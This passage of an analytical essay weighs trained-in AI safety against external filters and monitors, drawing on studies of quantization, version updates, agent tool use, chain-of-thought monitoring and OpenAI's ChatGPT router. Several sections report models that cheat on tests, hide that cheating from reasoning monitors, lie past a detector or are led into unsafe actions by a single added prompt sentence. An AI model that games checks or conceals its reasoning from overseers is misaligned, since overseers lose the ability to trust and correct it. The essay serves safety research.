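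Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested deliberative alignment with seven teacher models and six students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger teachers gave safer answers but did not reliably produce safer students. The students still gave some unsafe replies. When a student did so, its internal activations were closer to those of its own base model than when it replied safely. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that these replies come from base-model behavior that the newly learned reasoning did not replace. The evidence is a correlation, but it fits with the students' inconsistency. On many requests where a student failed once, most of eight further attempts were safe.

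They used this inconsistency to build a runtime safeguard. Like Sparrow's reranking, it picks one of eight answers, choosing the one whose activations least resemble the base model's. On three sets of attacks, this reduced the success rate by 28% to 35% on average, and by 22% to 48% for student models that had also gone through reinforcement learning. It also lowered scores by 7.6% on mathematics and 11.4% on general knowledge. A fairly crude outside check could therefore still catch about a third of the failures that remained after deliberative alignment.

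### Compression

Developers compress models to run them on cheaper hardware, usually by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. They often check the compressed model's quality first and test its safety later, if at all. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and quantization format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. In the worst case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in a 4-bit format called GPTQ, the main quality score rose by 8.5 points while the refusal rate fell by 68.

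The compression method mattered as much as the number of bits. Seven of the 11 models compressed with GPTQ or AWQ, a similar format, showed the problem. None of the six in a different 4-bit format did, nor did any in formats with more bits. A second AI judge labeled 11,470 answers again, and the classification of the dangerous cases didn't change. The results show that a developer can't infer a compressed model's safety from its quality, though they may not carry over to much larger models.

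Compressing the input can have a similar effect. Some systems turn long documents into a short internal summary before the model reads them, and *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) found that refusal rates fell with this kind of compression.

### New versions and negative flips

A new version of a model is not always safer than the old one. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested old and new models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. Violation rates fell in five families and rose in four, including increases of 14.9 percentage points for GPT and 22.8 for Grok.

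Even an update that improves average safety can make particular cases worse. A negative flip is a case that was right before an update and is wrong after it. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that flip this way. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, count only the cases that the old model got right:

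$$\mathrm{NFR} = P(\text{new model wrong} \mid \text{old model right})$$

Suppose an old model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and its successor refuses 950:

| | New model refuses | New model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Old model refused | 870 | 30 |
| Old model complied | 80 | 20 |

The new model fails in 50 cases, down from the old model's 100, but 30 of the 50 are new failures. The negative flip rate is 30 out of the 900 cases the old model handled correctly, or 3.3% (3.0% by the older definition, which divides by all 1,000 cases). A developer who retired a filter after studying only the old model's 100 failures would have missed these 30, which the filter might have caught.

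Sheng and Lu studied six real updates of open models, each of which raised average accuracy by 4 to 29 percentage points. On one set of programming problems, each old model had solved between 121 and 296, and its replacement failed between 17 and 40 of those. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain, because the old model failed some requests that the new one would have got right.

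Researchers count changed answers less often for safety, but there too, individual answers can change while the average stays about the same, as happened when researchers restored a retired safety prompt. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) found that 13% to 21% of answers on some tests switched between biased and unbiased after quantization, in either direction, without a significant change in the average.

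### When the inputs change

The largest gaps can appear when a model moves from answering questions to taking actions. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. They gave each to five open models as a chat message and again with tools available, such as one that starts a wire transfer. Then they took the requests a model had refused in chat and counted how often it made an unsafe tool call for the same purpose:

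| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after refusing in chat | Same, neutral system prompt | Same, safety reminders in system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Command R did well mainly because it seldom used tools. It made a tool call on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The second version changed the tools but also reworded the requests to name the tool to use, so the tools alone may not explain the whole gap.

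Gupta and colleagues scored the calls with 20 fixed rules, such as one that flags a missing approval. A permission check using the same rules would have blocked every unsafe call in the table. The rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of runs on harmless requests, but the check might have missed other kinds of harm, which the study could not count.

Models also become less safe under repeated pressure. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested models with a simulated user who kept pressing for harmful help. Nearly all replies were safe at the start, but the share of safe replies began to fall around the third or fourth turn and reached about 45% by the eleventh.

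Stronger models can be vulnerable to a much smaller change. In *History Anchors* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 were each given 100 scenarios in which an agent had already taken three harmful steps. None chose an unsafe next step. When the researchers added one sentence to the system prompt asking the model to stay consistent with its earlier behavior, the models chose an unsafe step in 91% to 98% of scenarios. A filter that judged only the proposed action would not have had that sentence in its input.

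A learned rule can become harmful when the facts change. Keeping a laboratory door locked is normally safe, for example, but not when people inside need to escape a fire. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) tested 12 models on choices like this, where an update made the usual safe action dangerous. All 12 stuck to the outdated choice more often on safety questions than on commonsense ones, by an average of 17.4 percentage points.

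Trained-in safety is also weaker in languages with little training data. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, cites an earlier finding that training on human feedback cut harmful output by about 45% in widely used languages but only 20% in others. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) suggests this is because harmful prompts in such languages were only weakly connected, inside the models, to the patterns that represent harm in English.

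### Filters degrade too

Supporters of retirement can fairly reply that filters have the same problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Every guard was less accurate on the new prompts. The smallest drop was 6.5 percentage points, for a version of IBM's Granite Guardian. Nemotron-Safety-8B's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 24.1%. The guards may have seen some of the public prompts in training. If so, the lower scores are closer to their real ability. A developer who keeps such a filter and never updates it may get very little protection.

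Whether an external filter still works after a change depends on what changed. Fine-tuning or compressing a chatbot doesn't alter the weights of a separate filter model, so a filter that reads only text should work about as well as before, provided the chatbot's writing hasn't changed too much. A probe needs rechecking because it reads the chatbot's internal activations. A new language or a new kind of attack affects both the filter and the chatbot's trained-in safety, and may defeat both. The case for keeping a text filter is therefore strongest when the developer expects to keep modifying the model.

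An outdated filter also does a poor job of screening training data. In *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025), researchers used guard models to screen a fine-tuning set made up entirely of harmful examples. Granite Guardian missed 3% of them and Llama Guard 3 missed 18%. The researchers then fine-tuned a small Llama model on the examples each guard missed. It scored 79% on a safety test after Granite Guardian's screening and 56% after Llama Guard's. When they added a misleading ending to every example, Granite Guardian missed 34%, and the model's score fell to 15%. The same guard probably would not catch the fine-tuned model's failures, though an updated one might.

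### How fast each layer can be repaired

If both layers become outdated, it matters which one a developer can fix sooner, and a filter's rules are quick to change. *Enmo Safety* (2026) tested automatic repairs to an outside safety layer around Claude Haiku 4.5, with another AI model proposing the changes. In seven rounds, the system accepted two new prompt clauses and rejected five proposals after testing them. One accepted clause cut refusals of harmless requests from 33.3% to 26.7% with no increase in unsafe behavior. The other lowered unsafe behavior from 1.1%, a single case out of about 90, to zero.

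Two of the rejected clauses would have raised unsafe behavior, one to 2.2% and the other to 3.3%. A quick fix can thus cause a regression, so filters need regression tests just as models do.

When trained-in safety gets worse in a new model, the repair can take until the next major version. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time against Google's Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. Attempts to elicit misinformation still succeeded 52.8% of the time against Gemma 4. The study used only three runs per model, too few for statistical significance, and its two AI judges often disagreed about what was harmful.

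Training can be quick, since Yong and Bach repaired s1.1 with 50 extra examples. For a commercial model, most of the delay probably comes from checking that the correction hasn't damaged anything else and releasing the new weights. A company that has published a model's weights can't correct the copies people have already downloaded. No study here timed the same repair in both a model and a filter, but a filter has a clear advantage in an emergency, at least when its developer knows what the filter is failing to catch.

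### Building safety into pretraining

Developers could also try to make trained-in safety less fragile by starting earlier. In pretraining, a model learns from a huge body of text before anyone teaches it to follow instructions or refuse requests. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, changed that text. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the dangers, turned the worst ones into refusals and moral lessons, and inserted a warning tag into unsafe passages. They then gave their 1.7-billion-parameter models ordinary safety training, followed by harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics. Attacks succeeded at these rates:

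| Model | After pretraining | After safety training | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining with a runtime check | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

All three looked almost perfectly safe before the fine-tuning, when a developer would be most likely to retire a filter. After the fine-tuning, safety pretraining prevented about two-fifths of the failures that appeared with ordinary pretraining, but the attack success rate with safety pretraining still rose from 0.7% to 23.0%.

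The best result needed a check that runs as the model writes. It looks one word fragment ahead and discards the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the warning tag. Like a probe, this check is less independent of the model than a separate guard. Some of its apparent benefit may come from the tags in the training data.

Removing harmful text, with no other change, made the model more vulnerable. After fine-tuning, 43.8% of attacks succeeded against a model trained only on the safest pages, compared with 38.8% for ordinary pretraining. Maini and colleagues explain that the model had never learned how to respond to harmful content, much like the robots whose filters kept them from experiencing a collision. Adding the rewritten pages lowered the rate to 33.6%, and adding the refusals lowered it to 25.1%.

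Safety pretraining is the slowest of these protections to repair, because correcting a mistake in the pretraining text can require retraining the model from scratch. Most companies that build products on someone else's model can't use it.

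## What can no longer be audited once a check is inside the model

A separate classifier leaves records that help developers find its mistakes, which they must do before they can repair it. Some of those records disappear when the classifier's behavior is trained into the model's weights. Developers can also lose evidence if they reward the model for satisfying a monitor, because the absence of flags from that monitor may then be weak evidence of how the model behaves.

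### One blocked request, with and without a classifier

Suppose a school nurse asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is dangerous for a child. A separate classifier scores the request 0.83 for self-harm, above the operator's threshold of 0.80, so the system blocks it. The system logs the time, category, score, threshold and classifier version.

If the nurse complains, a reviewer can look up the entry and see that the request scored barely over the threshold. Before raising the threshold to 0.85, the operator can apply the new value to last month's scores and count how many blocked requests would have gone through. If the new threshold works badly, the operator can restore the old one without changing the chatbot.

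Now suppose the developer has trained the same caution into the model and retired the classifier. The nurse receives a polite refusal, and the operator has much less to work with:

| Record | Separate classifier | Model that declines |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | In the log | In the log, if the operator keeps conversations |
| Version | The classifier's | The whole model's |
| Score | In the log | Approximate, by repeating the request |
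| Threshold | In the log, and adjustable | Gone |
| Category or rule | Often in the log | Gone, apart from the model's own account |
| Preview of a rule change | Apply it to old traffic | Retrain the model, then test it |
| Way to undo a change | Restore the old setting | Restore the old model, with all its other differences |

The operator can approximate a score by sending the request 100 times. If the model refuses 83 times, its true refusal rate for that request is probably between 76% and 90%. But this requires the exact model version the nurse used, and it doesn't give the operator a threshold to adjust. The operator can also ask the model why it refused, but the answer is new text that may have little to do with the cause of the refusal.

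Error rates can still be measured in both systems, but this takes more work without the classifier. If reviewers read 200 blocked requests from the classifier's log and find 60 harmless ones, about 30% of its blocks are mistakes, give or take 6 points. To make the same estimate for the model, reviewers must first find its refusals, which have no fixed wording. The model may also give a vague answer or change the subject, as BlenderBot did, so the user may not realize there is a decision to appeal. Finding such cases in practice requires running another classifier over the conversations, which is in effect a new monitor.

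A separate guard is also easier to test because it makes only one kind of decision. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports the rates of false alarms and misses for a guard called LR-Guard. On the test set that matched its training data, one version wrongly flagged 6.1% of safe prompts and missed 13.4% of unsafe ones. On another collection of prompts, it wrongly flagged 40.1% of the safe ones and missed 6.0% of the unsafe ones. An operator who saw the second result could raise the threshold for flagging or choose a different guard.

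### What a model learns from a monitor's verdicts

A model can behave correctly in training for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Similarly, a model rewarded for satisfying a monitor may learn the conduct the monitor was meant to ensure, or it may learn only how to avoid what the monitor detects.

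In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had a monitor read a reasoning model's chain of thought, and they penalized the model when that reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on the task. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) summarizes the finding that models under this kind of pressure could learn to hide their thinking while still misbehaving.

OpenAI did not directly optimize the reasoning of its two gpt-oss models during training, because it wanted the reasoning to remain useful as evidence. As a result, the reasoning can contain language that doesn't meet the company's safety policies, and OpenAI tells developers to filter or summarize it before showing it to users.

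Anwar, Bakker and colleagues followed the process over time in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026). They gave a small Qwen model programming problems with two visible tests and a third hidden one. The model could solve the problem properly or cheat by writing code that passed only the visible tests. Before the main training, the researchers showed it some examples of cheating so that it would try both approaches. A monitor read the model's reasoning but not its code, and the model received a higher reward when the monitor judged it honest.

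Cheating declined for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps. Then the model's reasoning stopped revealing the cheating, and the cheating returned. To a developer who trusted the monitor, continuing to train would have looked even more successful than stopping early, because only the hidden test revealed the renewed cheating.

In two other tasks, mathematics and translating theorems into a formal language, the reasoning became misleading even when the researchers rewarded only final answers. Leaving the monitor out of training therefore doesn't guarantee that it will stay reliable. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward slowed the growth of cheating but made the reasoning even less informative.

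The team's remedy was to reward reasoning that helps predict the answer. For each problem $x$ the model makes 16 attempts, each with reasoning $z_i$ and an answer $o_i$. The extra reward is based on

$$\hat I_i = \log \pi(o_i \mid z_i, x) - \log \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} \pi(o_i \mid z_k, x)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to the answer. The first term uses the attempt's own reasoning, and the second averages over the reasoning from all 16 attempts. If the reasoning is so generic that it would fit any answer, the two terms are equal and the model earns nothing extra. With this reward added, the model unlearned cheating on the programming problems and never took it up in mathematics. In the theorem task cheating became less common but did not disappear.

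### When training against a lie detector produced honesty

Training against a monitor doesn't always lead to concealment. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied which conditions decide the outcome. They built 65,000 examples, each with a question, background facts, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicted the facts. They then trained a probe on 5% of the examples to detect lies from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B.

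The detector then helped label the remaining examples. Simulated raters gave a truthful answer 1 point, a lie that the detector missed 2 points, and a lie that it caught −1. The best strategy was therefore to lie without being caught. Cundy and Gleave trained models on these labels with two algorithms. GRPO has the model write its own answers and rewards the better ones, so the model can explore. DPO learns from the fixed pairs of answers. Three of the resulting models gave these results:

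| Algorithm | Lies the detector caught during labeling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of questions the model answered with a lie jumped to a vast majority once the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. With DPO, the share rose gradually and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors.

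With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty for drifting from an honest reference model brought lying under GRPO close to zero, while a weak penalty produced undetected lies about 90% of the time. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, an algorithm with little exploration, a strong penalty for drifting from a trusted model, and a separate monitor kept out of training.

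These results suggest that the distillation method matters for filters too. Rewriting a model's training answers resembles DPO, because the model trains on fixed examples and gets no feedback on its own attempts to satisfy the filter. The main risk of rewriting is that the model copies the filter's mistakes. Using the filter as a reward in reinforcement learning, as the Qwen team did, gives the model many chances to find answers the filter wrongly accepts. However, Cundy and Gleave used a single dataset and started with a model already trained to be honest. They also doubt that developers of the largest models would accept such a strong pull toward a reference model.

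In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used reinforcement learning with probes to reward the model Gemma-3-12B for correcting or withdrawing false claims. The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training couldn't earn rewards by changing its own activations. The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, and the probes still ranked its corrections about as well as before.

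Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained weights alone. The other 48 required probes at runtime to find suspect claims and prompt the model to correct them. Training against the probes worked, but retiring them would have lost most of the benefit. Prasad and colleagues caution that more training might still teach a model to evade the probes.

### Why the same monitor is weaker evidence afterward

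The value of a monitor's silence depends on how often the monitor would have raised an alarm if something were wrong. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues started from a programming model that had learned to cheat while satisfying its monitor. They had deliberately picked a version that did this often. They then retrained it with a stricter form of their information reward, without using the monitor's verdicts. Their reported rates give these figures for 1,000 answers:

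| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating answers | 863 | 266 |
| Cheating answers flagged | 12 | 99 |
| Other answers flagged | 4 | 29 |
| Share of unflagged answers that cheat | 86% | 19% |

Before the retraining, the monitor flagged fewer than 2% of answers, but 86% of the unflagged answers were cheating, the same share as among all answers. The low alarm rate could therefore be mistaken for good behavior, and the absence of an alarm was no evidence that an answer was honest. After the retraining, the model cheated less and the monitor was more informative, though it still missed over 60% of the cheating. Simply rewarding longer reasoning raised the monitor's catch rate only from 1.4% to 3.9%.

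Probes can lose their value in the same way. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) describes training runs in which a probe's score fell to its minimum, but the model still cheated in every run. It concludes that any monitor used in training needs a separate check on behavior.

After a filter's verdicts have been used to train a model, the filter can be kept running in shadow mode, where it logs violations without blocking them. If it then logs almost none, that doesn't show whether the model has become safe or has learned to fail in ways the filter doesn't detect.

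A monitor held out of training helps to tell these cases apart because training never rewarded the model for exploiting that monitor's particular mistakes. In Anwar and colleagues' programming task, the hidden third test was the held-out monitor. Prasad and colleagues used one set of probes to find false claims and another to reward corrections. On the trained model's answers with corrections inserted, 85% of the claims flagged by the detection probes were false, and the probes found 56% of all the false claims.

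A held-out monitor may still share the training monitor's blind spots if the two are similar. It also loses some independence each time developers use its results to choose which version of a model to release, because they are then favoring models that pass it.

An old monitor's scores may still be useful. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, many of the undetected lies scored just below the detector's threshold but well above truthful answers. Lowering the threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms. An operator can make that adjustment only if the detector is still installed and its scores are available.

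Developers also need to know which monitors they have trained against, and have sometimes been wrong. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines an incident in which some of OpenAI's automated graders could read models' reasoning during training. The affected grader scored 1.5% of training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI discovered the error when it built a system to scan its past training runs. Anthropic made a similar mistake, exposing the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

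OpenAI found no measurable effect on the graders' scores or on how well monitors could use the reasoning. The reviewer considered this moderately strong evidence and said it removed about 80% of the added concern. But the tests could have missed a rare effect. If a model had mentioned a dangerous goal in one of every thousand affected attempts and the grader had marked down those attempts each time, the model could have learned to stop mentioning the goal while its overall monitoring score stayed the same. The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that training had suppressed something like this.

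Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that a new model may inherit the misleading habits that such errors cause if developers start training it on an affected model's reasoning.

### Guards that no longer write out their reasons

Some external guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Researchers have begun to replace this text with hidden computation to save time, which makes it possible to measure what a system gains by giving up the written record of its reasoning. The guard stays outside the chatbot, so its verdicts and version numbers remain available.

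CoLaGuard, the guard introduced in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (May 2026), first learned to write step-by-step reasons. Its developers then removed the written steps a few at a time and had the model pass its internal state forward instead. The final version takes six hidden steps and writes only the verdict:

| Guard (8 billion parameters) | Time per request | Tokens written | Combined accuracy score |
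|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner, written reasons | 4.41 seconds | 289 | 83.77 |
| CoLaGuard, hidden steps | 0.34 seconds | 13 | 83.78 |
| Llama Guard 3, no reasoning | 0.11 seconds | 4 | 75.55 |

CoLaGuard was 12.9 times faster than the guard with written reasons and just as accurate. Its hidden reasoning steps do affect its decisions, since its score fell to 80.92 when the researchers removed all six. A reviewer handling an appeal can no longer read those steps. CoLaGuard's developers acknowledge that it may have inherited biases from its training examples, and that hiding the reasoning may make them harder to detect.

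LR-Guard (October 2026) is designed to give fast verdicts that can still be explained. Its teacher guard, ARBITER, writes the best case that a prompt is harmless, the best case that it is harmful, and a comparison of the two. LR-Guard was trained to represent these three stages internally. If someone asks for an explanation, a second set of trained weights reconstructs the text from the saved internal state. LR-Guard takes 0.5 seconds to give a verdict, or 2.8 seconds with the explanation, compared with 9.8 seconds for the teacher.

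The reconstruction is weak evidence of how LR-Guard reached its verdict. LR-Guard produces it after the decision, and the training target was the teacher's text, so a convincing explanation may describe how the teacher would have reasoned. One person checked 100 examples and found that all three parts of the reconstruction preserved the teacher's meaning in 72. The reconstructed conclusion agreed with LR-Guard's verdict in 85. In the other 15, the explanation could not have been a faithful account of the decision.

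Islam and colleagues also tested whether the hidden states affect the verdict by replacing the states for one prompt with those from another. States from a prompt with the same correct label made LR-Guard more confident in the right answer on average, and states from a prompt with the opposite label generally made it less confident. The hidden states therefore influence the decision, but the test doesn't show that the reconstructed text describes that influence correctly. To show that, researchers would need to change the consideration named in an explanation and see whether the verdict changes as the explanation implies.

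An operator could still use the explanations to choose cases for human review, starting with those where the explanation and the verdict disagree. Even reasoning written before the decision has a similar weakness. Anwar and colleagues' cheating model often described a general solution in its reasoning and then wrote a program that fitted only the tests.

### Whether interpretability could replace the log

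Supporters of retirement can point out that classifiers are opaque too. Nobody can tell from a score of 0.83 why the nurse's question looked dangerous, or read the reason directly from the classifier's weights. If researchers learn to read a model's internal rules, an auditor might learn more by inspecting its trained-in safety directly than from any log of scores.

The first point is correct, but much of the log's value doesn't depend on understanding the classifier. An operator can count the classifier's mistakes, rerun old requests and change its threshold without knowing how it works inside. Engineers audit many other safety devices the same way, and in chemical plants auditability is a formal requirement for a protective layer.

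Interpretability researchers in 2026 can often detect that a model represents a concept. Prasad and colleagues' probe for false claims scored 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Experiments like the one on LR-Guard can also show that a group of internal states affects a decision. Neither result gives an auditor the complete rule a model follows when it refuses, including its exceptions. Prasad and colleagues call the mechanisms behind their model's improvement "elusive", and CoLaGuard's developers say they need more experiments to determine what each hidden step contributes.

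An auditor who relies on a probe would also need to keep it running, record its version and scores, and check that nobody had trained the model against it. The probe would then be an external safeguard, though one that only monitors. Interpretability could therefore justify replacing a blocking filter with a monitor sooner than it could justify removing every external check.

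## Safeguards that AI companies have removed, kept or lost

The best-documented case of a company retiring an AI safeguard is OpenAI's removal of a ChatGPT router that sent people in distress to a different model. One reason OpenAI gave was the new default model's safety scores, which are public.

### OpenAI's router for people in distress

GPT-5 came to ChatGPT in August 2025 in two main versions: Instant, which answers quickly, and Thinking, which reasons first. A router chose between them. On September 2, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the router would soon also send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. The company argued that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate because it trains them with deliberative alignment.

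Testing had begun by September 28, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described the router in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. The router judged each message separately and switched models only temporarily. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

Five days later, OpenAI began routing sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected automatic routing or any model that doesn't reason. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for October 3 describe a retrained Instant that "performs just as well as GPT-5 Thinking" on such conversations. The reasoning model therefore lost much of its role in these conversations two months before the change that made the news.

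OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that more than 170 mental health experts helped with the retraining. It also introduced two tests. The mental health test covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the emotional reliance test covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. Both consist of conversations that earlier models had handled badly, so failure rates on them are far higher than in ordinary use.

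In November, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) put the old and new Instant beside the reasoning model. These are the shares of replies that did not break OpenAI's policies:

| Test | Instant, August | Instant, October | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 25.1% | 94.4% | 46.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 68.8% | 98.6% | 81.2% |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 89.3% | 89.3% | 95.9% |
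| Self-harm, instructions | 85.8% | 94.3% | 97.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 68.3% | 85.0% | 97.4% |

The retrained Instant handled users who showed signs of delusions or mania far better than Thinking did, so keeping the old route would have hurt those users. But "just as well" is a generous summary, because Instant failed more than twice as often as Thinking with users who stated an intent to harm themselves.

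### The December removal

On December 11, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and ended automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and subscribers to Go, its $5 plan. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* give the reason as "to maximize choice" and don't mention distress. OpenAI made its safety argument in comments to WIRED. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, the company justified the loss of the safety feature by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks.

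OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) contains these scores:

| Test | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 88.3% | 99.5% | 91.5% |
| Emotional reliance | 94.5% | 93.8% | 95.5% |
| Self-harm | 92.5% | 93.8% | 96.3% |
| Hate | 89.7% | 80.2% | 92.3% |
| Jailbreaks | 97.6% | 87.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-5.2 Instant scored much better than its predecessor on mental health and slightly better on self-harm. It scored worse on resisting jailbreaks, which OpenAI attributed partly to grading errors and partly to a real regression on requests about illicit activity.

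For a decision about routing, though, it is more useful to compare GPT-5.2 Instant with GPT-5.2 Thinking, the model a distressed user might otherwise have reached. The card reports tests of each model alone, not of ChatGPT with and without the router, but its scores still put some limits on what routing could have changed. On the self-harm test, Instant failed in 62 of every 1,000 conversations and Thinking in 37. If both models answered the same conversations, Thinking must have answered safely in at least 25 of the 62 where Instant failed, or 40%. On the mental health test, sending everyone to Thinking instead of Instant would have raised failures from 5 in 1,000 to 85.

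Based on these figures, the best policy would have been to keep routing self-harm conversations to Thinking and leave delusion conversations with Instant. This assumes the router recognized every such conversation, but the card doesn't give its detection rate. The card also doesn't give the number of test conversations, so the 2.5-point gap on self-harm could be due to chance.

It is also unclear from OpenAI's release notes how much of the distress routing was left to remove. If the October rule still applied, most free users in distress were already getting an Instant model, so the December change took little away from them. But the news reports describe the safety routing as something free users lost in December.

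### Cost, speed and the users who kept the router

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to drop the router. A source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. The router was also expensive. According to figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited by The Decoder, the share of free users using reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% shortly after the router's launch, and the share of subscribers to Plus, a more expensive plan, rose from 7% to 24%. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats the change as a way to save money. OpenAI itself told WIRED that it made the change because free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience, and said it might restore the router for them once the technology improved.

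Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. They could also use GPT-5.2 Instant, so if the model's safety had been the deciding factor, the argument for removing the router would have applied to them too. The commercial explanation fits the difference better, because subscribers pay for reasoning and were already using it more. In June 2026 OpenAI gave Plus and Pro users a setting that controls whether Instant automatically switches to a reasoning mode on harder questions.

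OpenAI would have had much the same financial incentive to drop the router if the self-harm scores had been somewhat worse. A company that removes a safeguard to save money can still be right that the model no longer needs it.

### The scores after the router was gone

OpenAI removed GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT on June 12, 2026, six months after its scores helped justify the change. Its successors have scored lower on self-harm tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares four generations of Instant on two tests. In one, the model writes the next reply in a fixed conversation. In the other, a simulated user keeps the conversation going, and a grader checks every message the model sends.

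| Model | Fixed self-harm conversations | Simulated self-harm conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 93.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 88.4% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 87.8% | 91.3% |

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the share of unsafe messages in the simulated conversations rose from 2.4% to 8.7%. In the system card, OpenAI tests each category for statistical significance only against the previous model, and on that basis describes GPT-5.5 Instant as comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant. Safety can therefore decline a little with each model without any single decline being statistically significant. A developer who has retired a safeguard because of one model's score should also compare each later model with that score.

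The decline may be smaller than it looks, because the tests are noisy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) lists GPT-5.2 Instant at 92.0% on the simulated conversations, more than five points below the figure published two months later. But the card also reports that GPT-5.3 did worse than GPT-5.2 on self-harm in both kinds of test. OpenAI also looked at live conversations before releasing GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 and saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm. This is reassuring but weak evidence because, as OpenAI explained in November, such replies are so rare that small live trials have wide error bars.

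In May 2026, OpenAI added an external safeguard for some of the same conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short notes about earlier signs of danger. A separate model writes the notes, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations, because a request that looks harmless on its own may look different given what the user wrote before. The system keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

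With the update, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses in difficult tests spanning several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Part of the gain may come from training, because OpenAI also taught the model to use the notes. Even so, the model evidently still had failures that outside help could reduce. The notes also record what a particular user said in an earlier conversation, which training cannot put into the weights in advance.

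### Corrective lines in Claude's system prompt

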